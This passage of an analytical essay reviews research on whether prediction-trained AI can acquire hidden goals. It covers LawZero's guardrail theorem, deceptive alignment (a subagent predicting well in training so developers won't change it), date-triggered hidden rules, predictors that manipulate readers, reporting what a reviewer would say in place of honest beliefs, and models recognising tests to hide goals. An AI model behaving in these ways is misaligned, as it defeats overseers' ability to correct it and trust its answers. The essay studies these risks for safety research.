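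An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. In its simplest case, a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with one dimension per question. Suppose there are a million questions, 10,000 of which concern harm. On average, those 10,000 account for 1 percent of the squared error. The chance that they account for 2 percent or more is at most exp[−(d/2) · D], or about 10^−850, where d is the number of dimensions and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between probabilities of 2 and 1 percent, is 0.0039. But a network's answers all depend on the same parameters, so it may have far fewer independent ways to err. With 100 of them, one of which affects harm, the same formula gives a bound of 0.82, which is hardly any protection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent can shrink toward zero if harmful errors lie in directions where networks commonly vary.

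The guardrail's formula creates another difficulty. If a predictor gives the same answer to every question about harm, the predicted risk is the same for releasing and withholding, so for any positive α the guardrail withholds nothing. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting a network with all its outputs near 1/2, because it would then be far from rating anything safe. That would help if the guardrail blocked every risk above a fixed level, but theirs compares two risks, and an untrained network gives both about the same value. If this guardrail were used on a chatbot, the untrained network would approve whatever the chatbot wrote, and R_shell could be close to 1. A sharper version of the theorem weights each band by the chance that training is in it at the time, so untrained networks need not count against a finished one.

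Even with the guardrail, the exact posterior might not be safe, because small risks can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each add 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and the effects add up, a one-in-a-million risk becomes about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the posterior's whole deployment stays within the limit. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or interactions between several predictors.

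### What LawZero has yet to build or test

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They describe properties that J must have without committing to a formula, although they intend training to remove the kind of inconsistency that Richardson equated with losses. Approximating the posterior efficiently is also an open problem. They don't plan to start from an existing language model, but they suggest that fine-tuning one on contextualised data could provide early evidence.

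LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, presents the case as resting on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. It mentions proposed experiments but no results. LawZero's *Research* web page includes one experimental study of existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's processing of one sentence by adding noise to its internal signals or switching some of them off. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could tell which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers sometimes switch off signals during training, a model might use this ability to notice that it is being trained. The study doesn't test the planned predictor or whether dangerous predictors are rare. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November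 2026).

### The doubled weight under the new definitions

Bengio and colleagues don't return to the classifier with double weight on one class, but their definitions are precise enough to test it. Its objective adds up, over all the recorded scans,

−w(label) · log Q(label | scan)

with w = 2 for tumours and w = 1 for healthy scans. Every scan and label in the sum belongs to the past, so a shuffle leaves these questions unchanged, and σQ gives the same answers to them as Q. The sum is therefore the same for both predictors, and the objective is consequence-invariant whatever the weights are. So is every other loss that scores only recorded labels, including absolute error and focal loss.

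The resulting predictor may still fail the test. Suppose the records are tosses of a coin that the prior treats as certainly fair, and the engineer doubles the weight on heads. A network that can't tell one toss from another will give heads a probability of 2/3 on every toss, including tomorrow's. Swapping heads and tails for tomorrow's toss changes the probability of heads on that toss from 2/3 to 1/3, so the predictor is not invariant.

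This is possible only because the doubled loss has many best predictors. If an invariant objective has exactly one best predictor, Q, then Q must be invariant, because σQ is equally good and so must be the same predictor. The doubled loss scores only answers about recorded tosses, so a predictor could give any answer about tomorrow's without changing its loss. The 2/3 for tomorrow comes from the way the network generalises.

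LawZero's own objective must also score answers about the future, or the posterior couldn't be its only minimum. If an engineer applied the doubled weight there, the condition would detect it. The expected loss on tomorrow's toss would be

−2 · ½ · log Q(heads) − ½ · log Q(tails)

The expected loss is 0.95 for the predictor that gives heads a probability of 2/3 and 1.30 for the one that gives heads 1/3, so the objective is not invariant. Whether an objective with the doubled weight is invariant therefore depends on whether the weight applies to recorded labels or to forecasts.

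In both cases, the doubled loss breaches the requirement that only the posterior may minimise J. Strictly, plain log loss on recorded labels breaches it too, since it doesn't determine answers about the future and gives 0.75 instead of 0.67 after three heads in four tosses of the coin of unknown bias. But after 3,000 heads in 4,000 tosses, plain log loss agrees with the posterior, while the doubled loss gives 0.86. By the newer definitions, then, doubling the weight on recorded labels makes the predictor inaccurate, as label smoothing and focal loss do, but these definitions give no reason to say that its training rewarded a goal. LawZero's plain-language account supports the same conclusion. Under that account, a system cares about the consequences of its outputs only if those consequences influence the outputs, which they can't do through a loss computed on old scans.

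The posterior also distinguishes class weights from duplicate records, which log loss cannot do. Learning the same fact a second time adds no information, so a duplicate record affects the posterior only as evidence about how the data was collected. Since the prior also covers data collection, the posterior can account for how a case-control study recruited its participants without class weights.

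If the ban on feedback applies to code, the engineer who doubled the weight because she dreaded missed tumours did not break it. The number 2 in her program stays the same whatever happens to patients, and training never estimates what will happen to them. If the ban applies to reasons, she broke it, because she penalised missed tumours more heavily to avoid their consequences in the clinic. But an auditor couldn't enforce this version by reading the code, because the engineer who expected more tumours wrote identical code.

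LawZero's own design counts against the version about reasons. Bengio and colleagues require J to give substantial weight to questions about harm, presumably because mistakes there can do serious harm. If that reason were enough to make a weight illegitimate, LawZero would be breaking its own rule. The weight on a question is the same whichever answer is correct, so the best answer is still the posterior's, just as doubling the weight on every scan of an older patient left the best outputs unchanged. The weight expresses a preference about errors, as every proper loss does. A more workable rule is that the harm a mistake could do may influence which questions the predictor learns to answer best, but not which answer it leans towards. Making the posterior the only minimum already guarantees this.

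The line between belief and preference has therefore moved since March. Fornasiere and colleagues placed it in the loss formula, and they wanted both the finished estimator and every update to be independent of any utility function over the effects of the estimator's predictions. In the newer paper, Bengio and colleagues require this only of training. LawZero's approach to choosing among self-consistent forecasts has also changed. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested ignoring the consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future, whereas the scaffold may now pick the safest one. In the copy of the newer paper on LawZero's website, Bengio and colleagues write that the predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions, but in the version dated 14 July 2026 they write that it "is given no stake". The second wording fits their definitions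 better, because both describe only the training.

### Dependence on the prior and the data

The prior determines which rearrangements count as shuffles, so a lopsided prior can hide a lopsided predictor. Suppose there are only two theories, and they fit every record equally well, but one implies that a merger will succeed and the other that it will fail. Bengio and colleagues favour a prior that gives more weight to theories with shorter descriptions. The usual version doubles a theory's weight for each bit saved, so if the theory that implies success is one bit shorter, the posterior probability of success is 2/3. No shuffle can simply exchange the two outcomes, because their prior probabilities differ. The factor of 2 is now in the prior instead of the loss, so it passes every formal test. Which theory is shorter may depend on the language used to write them down.

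Bengio and colleagues accept that their condition gives "neutrality only up to the evenness of the prior". They also show why any definition that the posterior always satisfies has this limit. If the prior assigned probability 1 to the system publishing the forecasts that steer the marker to +3, those forecasts would be the posterior and would count as invariant. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask for a broad prior chosen only for how well it explains evidence. This is reasonable advice, since nobody can forecast without a prior, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that developers have followed it.

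Selective data cause a similar problem. If someone removed every report of a certain hazard, even a correctly computed posterior would give the hazard a low probability, and the guardrail would let it through. The predictor would still count as safe, because the definition of "dangerous" uses the posterior's estimate of harm. Bengio and colleagues think such a selection would be difficult to arrange, especially with contextualised data, and very unlikely to arise by accident. They exclude deliberate attacks from their analysis and leave open whether ordinary data contain enough information about the hazards that matter.

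### Whether rarity survives training

Nobody can certify either factor in the bound by testing. If auditors examined 1,000 random predictors from one band and found none dangerous, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the dangerous share was below about 0.3 percent. Bengio and colleagues agree that such searches can refute a claim that R_shell is small but can't establish it. Invariance is also hard to confirm from a predictor's answers, so they hope to guarantee it through the design of the objective.

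Showing that dangerous predictors are rare at the start of training would not be enough. Networks that predict text well are also extremely rare among random ones, yet training finds them because they have a low loss. Bengio and colleagues reply that they compare only predictors within a band of similar J values, and that consequence-invariant training has no signal that singles out the dangerous ones in that band. Training could still favour them by accident. Suppose 1 percent of the random networks in a band have some feature that makes them learn quickly, but 90 percent of the dangerous ones have it. If training kept only networks with this feature, the dangerous share would rise by a factor of 90.

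They propose to look for such features by testing whether gradients, errors or the curvature of the loss can predict membership of a harmless stand-in for the dangerous set. The test is sensible, but its baseline is hard to obtain because C_bad compares trained networks with random ones that have equally low loss, and ordinary random sampling would almost never find such networks. They suggest using methods from statistical physics to estimate how common these networks are.

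Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result that doesn't require C_bad to be small. If training converges to the posterior, the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior with its guardrail, however common dangerous predictors were during training. But this result holds only in the limit of unlimited computation, so a developer can't use it to determine whether the network an actual training run produces is safe.

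## Whether the loss settles what the trained model pursues

After training a classifier, the hospital can delete the code that computes the loss, and the classifier will work exactly as before. The loss shaped the network, but the network need not represent the loss, let alone act to keep it low.

The word "loss" can be confusing because people use it for the formula, for the numbers computed from it during training, and for something an agent might want to minimise. Theorems about proper losses concern the formula, while training uses the numbers to adjust the network's parameters. A network has the goal of a low loss only if those adjustments happen to produce a mechanism that represents the loss and selects outputs to reduce it. Likewise, an agent trained by reinforcement learning need not adopt its reward as a goal.

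This counts against both halves of LawZero's example. A loss that contains a preference may not produce a network with that preference. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs using heavily weighted losses, and these networks labelled images much as unweighted ones did. A loss that encodes only beliefs may also produce a network with goals. Suppose two networks give identical outputs on every training scan, but one contains a rule that labels every scan dated after 2030 as healthy. Their losses are equal, so training gives no reason to prefer either.

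A hidden goal would be a rule that fits the training data, but so would a bug that crashes the program in 2030. The possibility of a hidden goal is therefore weak evidence for one. Anyone who expects a predictor to acquire goals needs to explain why training would produce a goal rather than one of the many other rules that fit the data.

### How a predictor might acquire a goal

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list several things that a language model trained only on prediction might be. It might model the world and predict what a particular source of text would contain. It might be an agent that wants accurate predictions in the long run, and so makes some bad ones now to make later ones easier. Or it might be an agent with an unrelated goal that predicts well during training so that developers won't change it. They call this last case *deceptive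 alignment*. All of these could reach a very low log loss.

To judge which is most likely, they ask how much information a network would need beyond a good model of the world. To pursue human preferences, a network would have to encode a complicated goal. It might be simpler for the network to be deceptive, encoding some crude long-term goal and working out what the developers want when necessary. Deception would simplify a predictor much less, because an instruction to output whatever comes next adds very little to a good model of the world.

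This is a reason to expect fewer hidden goals from log loss than from many other objectives, but it depends on the target being simple, not on it being neutral. Doubling a class weight adds only one number to the target, so the argument applies almost as well to log loss with that weight doubled.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that the network must also encode which source of text it is predicting, such as "whatever appeared on these websites between 2015 and 2022", and that this source has to cover prompts nobody ever posted online. A deceptive agent needs no fixed answer, since it can work out which one serves its goal. They suggest collecting training text in as simple a way as possible, to make the honest answer simpler to encode. These judgments about description length are not based on measurements and could easily be wrong about real networks.

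A predictor may also benefit from planning its own computation. For example, a network with limited time predicts the next move in a chess game better if it examines the promising lines first. Choosing what to compute to improve accuracy is already a small kind of goal-pursuit. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a network might search for useful programs and run one that has aims of its own. An agent with good aims would avoid running such a program because the results would be bad, but a pure predictor has no such reason. The network might also treat the outside world as another resource for prediction. Hubinger and colleagues consider it very hard to tell from behaviour whether a network draws the boundary between itself and the world in the right place.

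The training text is another possible source of goals. People plan, so a network that predicts their writing well needs some machinery for modelling plans. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that later reinforcement learning might first make the network predict a very helpful assistant, then strip away everything except the assistant's planning, which would now choose the network's outputs directly. They think it plausible but uncertain that the network would instead remain a predictor, but of a narrower range of text. Training on a reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model is mathematically equivalent to a Bayesian update, and this equivalence supports the second possibility. But it concerns the ideal outputs and doesn't show how a network computes them.

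A predictor with no goals of its own can still produce text that an agent with goals would write. In one example, a GPT-3.5 model wrote a short article about the future of AI and ended it by attributing the article to "an AI writer". OpenAI had already fine-tuned this model to follow instructions, which may have encouraged the answer. The better the requested text, the more likely a model is to attribute it to an AI. Similarly, an exceptionally strong chess game was probably played by people in 1990, but almost certainly by a machine in 2022.

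Suppose a predictor thinks that AI systems write 10 percent of research papers, and that an AI system is 20 times as likely as a person to write a paper as good as the one a user requests. It should then assign a probability of 2/(2 + 0.9), or 69 percent, to the requested paper having an AI author. If it also thinks that some of those AI authors would use the paper to manipulate readers, its honest predictions will sometimes be manipulative. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as a major danger even if the predictor is no more capable than a person. Such manipulation would not show that log loss had given the predictor a goal, though that may not matter to a reader who follows the paper's advice.

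### The case that imitation is probably safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that a program trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and rejects them all. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A program that gained control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, so training that improves the imitation should make this outcome less likely.

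Cohen and Hutter reject an argument about a predictor that plans its computation. Such a predictor might contain a *subagent* that directs its attention and aims to predict accurately. The subagent could then realise that it would predict better if it controlled more of the world's resources. They reply that the subagent would first need to believe that its choices affect the world. All its experience fits a simpler theory, in which its choices affect only the computation in progress and nothing matters once the prediction is complete. To believe otherwise, it would also need an account of how each possible choice would change the state of one particular computer on Earth. If networks favour simple theories, the subagent will plan only within the computation. Hubinger and colleagues would need a reason of this kind to expect the boundary to fall in the right place.

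Another argument is that a program able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which could pursue goals of its own. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs to be given a goal, a set of available actions and a description of what those actions do. Suppose a network is predicting the emails of somebody who wants to manufacture computers. Its planning routine may work out which emails would achieve that, but the network uses the result to predict the next word and sends no emails. This reply works for a predictor whose output people only read. If developers connect the output to an email account, the plans take effect, although they should still be of roughly human quality.

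Cohen and Hutter spend longest on deceptive alignment, an argument they trace to a 2019 paper on learned optimisation by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. A *learned optimiser* is a part of a network that searches for outputs that serve an objective, which may differ from the one in the training code. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, one part of the network computes what a person would do, and a subagent either passes this answer on or withholds it. During training the subagent always passes the answer on, which is meant to keep its own parameters unchanged until it can act freely. They note that the 2019 paper's examples come from reinforcement learning, so applying the argument to imitation takes an additional step.

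They raise two objections. First, the subagent must believe that it inhabits a computer that will still exist after the next adjustment to its parameters. A subagent that considers only the current computation would predict equally well, so accurate prediction gives it no reason to acquire that belief. Second, a subagent that always approves the answer could be replaced by a constant "yes", so training should gradually repurpose its parameters. They compare this with a network that learns to recognise both images and music, then loses its ability with music when engineers continue training it on images alone. They don't consider the second objection decisive, since parts of a network may share parameters in ways that complicate it.

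The disagreement depends largely on how much a predictor gains by understanding its own situation. Hubinger and colleagues agree that the gain is small at first, but expect it to grow. A network that knows how developers select training data can predict that data better, and one that understands itself can better predict text by similar systems. If so, the belief that Cohen and Hutter consider unnecessary would become more useful as more AI-written text enters the training data. That text would also weaken Cohen and Hutter's main argument, which assumes that the program is imitating people.

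Their evidence about people is also limited, because nobody has ever had the abilities that a very advanced system might have, so history doesn't show what a person would do with them. Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about safety. It doesn't show that the model has no goals, since a faithful imitation of an ambitious lawyer would act as though it wanted to win cases.

### Why rewarding true answers may not produce honest ones

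Suppose a predictor has no aims and developers want to know what it believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that training on its answers may not be enough to reveal this. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it reports the value the system considers most probable. Developers can't observe a system's beliefs, so they might reward true answers and hope to get honest ones. The difficulty comes from questions about *latent* facts, which the developers can't check.

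A system can be trained on a reviewer's labels to judge whether computer code is faulty. If every training example is easy enough for the reviewer to label correctly, a system that reports whether the code is faulty gives the same answers, and earns the same reward, as one that reports what the reviewer would say. Their answers differ on subtler programs, if the reviewer flags only one in ten of the faulty ones and never flags correct code. If both systems assign such a program a 90 percent chance of being faulty, the first reports 0.90 and the second reports 0.09, the chance that the reviewer would flag it.

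Friedl and colleagues prove two results. If the reviewer makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs as well as possible will simulate the reviewer. If the reviewer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided that training doesn't favour one successful system over another. They state that both results apply to systems that aren't agents, including the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and others proposed in 2025.

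A strictly proper loss doesn't solve the problem, because it elicits the system's belief about whatever the label records, and here the label records the reviewer's opinion. If training includes the subtle programs, log loss is lowest when the output is 0.09. That output would match the system's belief about what the reviewer will say, but it would badly mislead a user who took it as a belief about the code.

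The second result shows only that training may go wrong, and it depends on an assumption of indifference. That assumption could fail if code is easier for a network to learn about than reviewers are, in which case training would favour the honest system. The theorem also doesn't cover training on a network's internal signals as well as its answers. LawZero's requirement that only the posterior may minimise the objective would remove the indifference, because the posterior also specifies answers about facts that nobody observed, but LawZero has not yet produced a formula that meets this requirement. Until it does, the theorem is a good reason to test whether a network separates "this is true" from "people would say this", as Bengio and colleagues propose.

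### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

If the loss doesn't settle whether a network has goals, researchers might try to measure them in the trained network. Behaviour can't identify a goal without assumptions about how well the system pursues it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* and measure only how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a given goal predicts what it does.

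For a single choice between n actions, they consider imperfect agents that take each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). An agent with β = 0 acts at random, and a larger β makes it more reliable. The score is

max over β of E[log π_β(action | situation)] + log n

where π_β is the agent's probability for the action that the system actually took. The score is therefore the improvement in log-probability over a random guess, using the best value of β.

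Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model predicts its choices with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50/50 guess. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal that it can't influence.

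MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area, an agent that played perfectly also scored lower for that goal, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score stayed high when they used the method to search for a goal instead of assuming one, and the agent seemed to be heading for the nearest goal squares.

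The measure would count an accurate medical classifier as somewhat goal-directed if a hospital acts on its outputs, even if it was trained with plain log loss. This is awkward because the classifier may have no representation of treatment. Suppose it names the right class 80 percent of the time, for tumours and healthy scans alike, and patients receive the right treatment only if it does. The arithmetic is the same as for the mouse, so the classifier scores 0.19 for the goal of treating patients correctly. It scores zero if nobody acts on its outputs, and neither calculation uses the training loss.

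The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking the actions it takes, so they see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. A low score may only mean that the researchers tested the wrong goal. They must also run other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a small grid but may be impossible in a hospital.

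Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a second program to recognise goal-directed systems. They reasoned that an agent rewarded in only a few situations (*sparse* rewards) has to plan further ahead than one rewarded everywhere (*dense* rewards). They therefore defined goal-directedness as a ratio, such as how likely a policy is to result from sparse rewards divided by how likely it is to result from dense ones.

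Xu and Rivera compared policies that were best for some reward with random policies, in environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state; random policies did this more often. But their program couldn't reliably separate sparse from dense rewards in these environments. It learned to separate them in a simulated taxi game, but it failed an important check. When Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the goal-directedness rating hardly changed.

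They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. In the dense version, the loss covered every token in a text, and in the sparse version it covered one random token. A program that read the models' internal signals could tell the two versions apart, with above 70 percent accuracy in some tests, even for models trained on a different set of problems. It also placed models whose loss covered ten random tokens per text between the two.

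This is a real finding about training, but probably not about goals, because both versions use log loss. Averaged over the random choice of token, the sparse loss is essentially the same as the dense loss, so the same predictor is best for both. The program may have detected how noisy the training was, or how much the model had learned from each text. If sparse log loss did create a goal, that would be a striking counterexample to LawZero's claim, but Xu and Rivera would have to show that the models behaved differently in pursuit of something. They acknowledge that they have no reliable examples of goal-directed models to check their measure against.

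Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise both methods and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples are unconvincing. For example, they object that a mouse in a grid without cheese is indistinguishable from one looking for cheese, but MacDermott's measure scores both zero, which seems right if there is no cheese to reach. Their more serious objection is that a mouse's score can depend on how specifically we describe its goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or something yellow. They also show that the calculation becomes much harder when two mice respond to each other's choices.

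Rajcic and Søgaard tested the other method by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and using another program to identify which task each network had learned. The program did no better than chance, which they attribute to the many ways networks can implement the same goal. However, their program read the networks' raw parameters, whereas Xu and Rivera's read the signals a network produces as it processes text. Such signals are usually easier to interpret, so the failure is little evidence about whether Xu and Rivera's program worked. The two tasks also differed only in the data to classify, so it is doubtful that they count as different goals.

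### Tests that could overturn a claim about a model

A better test of a goal is to change what an output causes. Suppose the hospital reversed its instructions, so that the word "tumour" sent a patient home and the word "healthy" sent her for a biopsy. A system that was trying to get patients treated would swap the words once it learned of the change. A classifier that receives only the scan can't learn of the change, so its output would stay the same. This is true with or without a doubled weight, and no experiment is needed to establish it. MacDermott's score would not reflect the difference, since the classifier would now produce the right treatment 20 percent of the time and still score 0.19.

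For such a classifier, saying that a doubled weight creates a preference can only mean that the weight tilts its outputs. Engineers can check for a tilt by comparing the outputs with how often tumours appear in new scans, but a tilt would not show that the classifier cares what happens to patients.

A language model is different because its prompt can describe the consequences of its answer. Hubinger and colleagues propose telling a model that people will do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They would then repeat the question, but tell the model that people will ignore its answer. If the model favours simple experiments with predictable results only when told that people will follow its forecast, it is probably choosing outcomes that make its forecasts accurate. This result would be evidence against the claim that a model trained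 on log loss alone has no goals.

The bank forecast could serve as a similar test. Suppose a model knows that forecasts of a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run would each be correct if published, and it chooses 10 percent in 80 of 100 trials. It may favour the calmer outcome or simply low numbers. If researchers instead ask for the chance of *no* run, the forecast that leads to the calmer outcome becomes 90 percent. A model that favours that outcome would switch to 90 percent, while one that favours low numbers would still answer 10 percent.

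Even then, the model might be predicting what a responsible journalist would print. Hubinger and colleagues suggest giving people the same questions, since a model that is much more agentic than they are is not simply predicting a typical person. Testing a model before and after reinforcement learning would also help. If only the later version follows the outcome, reinforcement learning is probably the cause. But a model that recognised the test could hide its goal, so passing such tests doesn't establish that a model has none.

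Researchers would have to look inside the network to make further progress. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their measure to goals defined over a network's hidden signals. Finding a signal that accompanies forecasts of calm would not be enough, since a pure predictor must also represent calm to forecast it. Researchers would also need to alter the signal and see what changes. If the model's predictions about the consequences of each published number changed, the signal would be part of its beliefs. If those predictions stayed the same but the model chose a different number, that would be better evidence of a preference than its training loss could provide.
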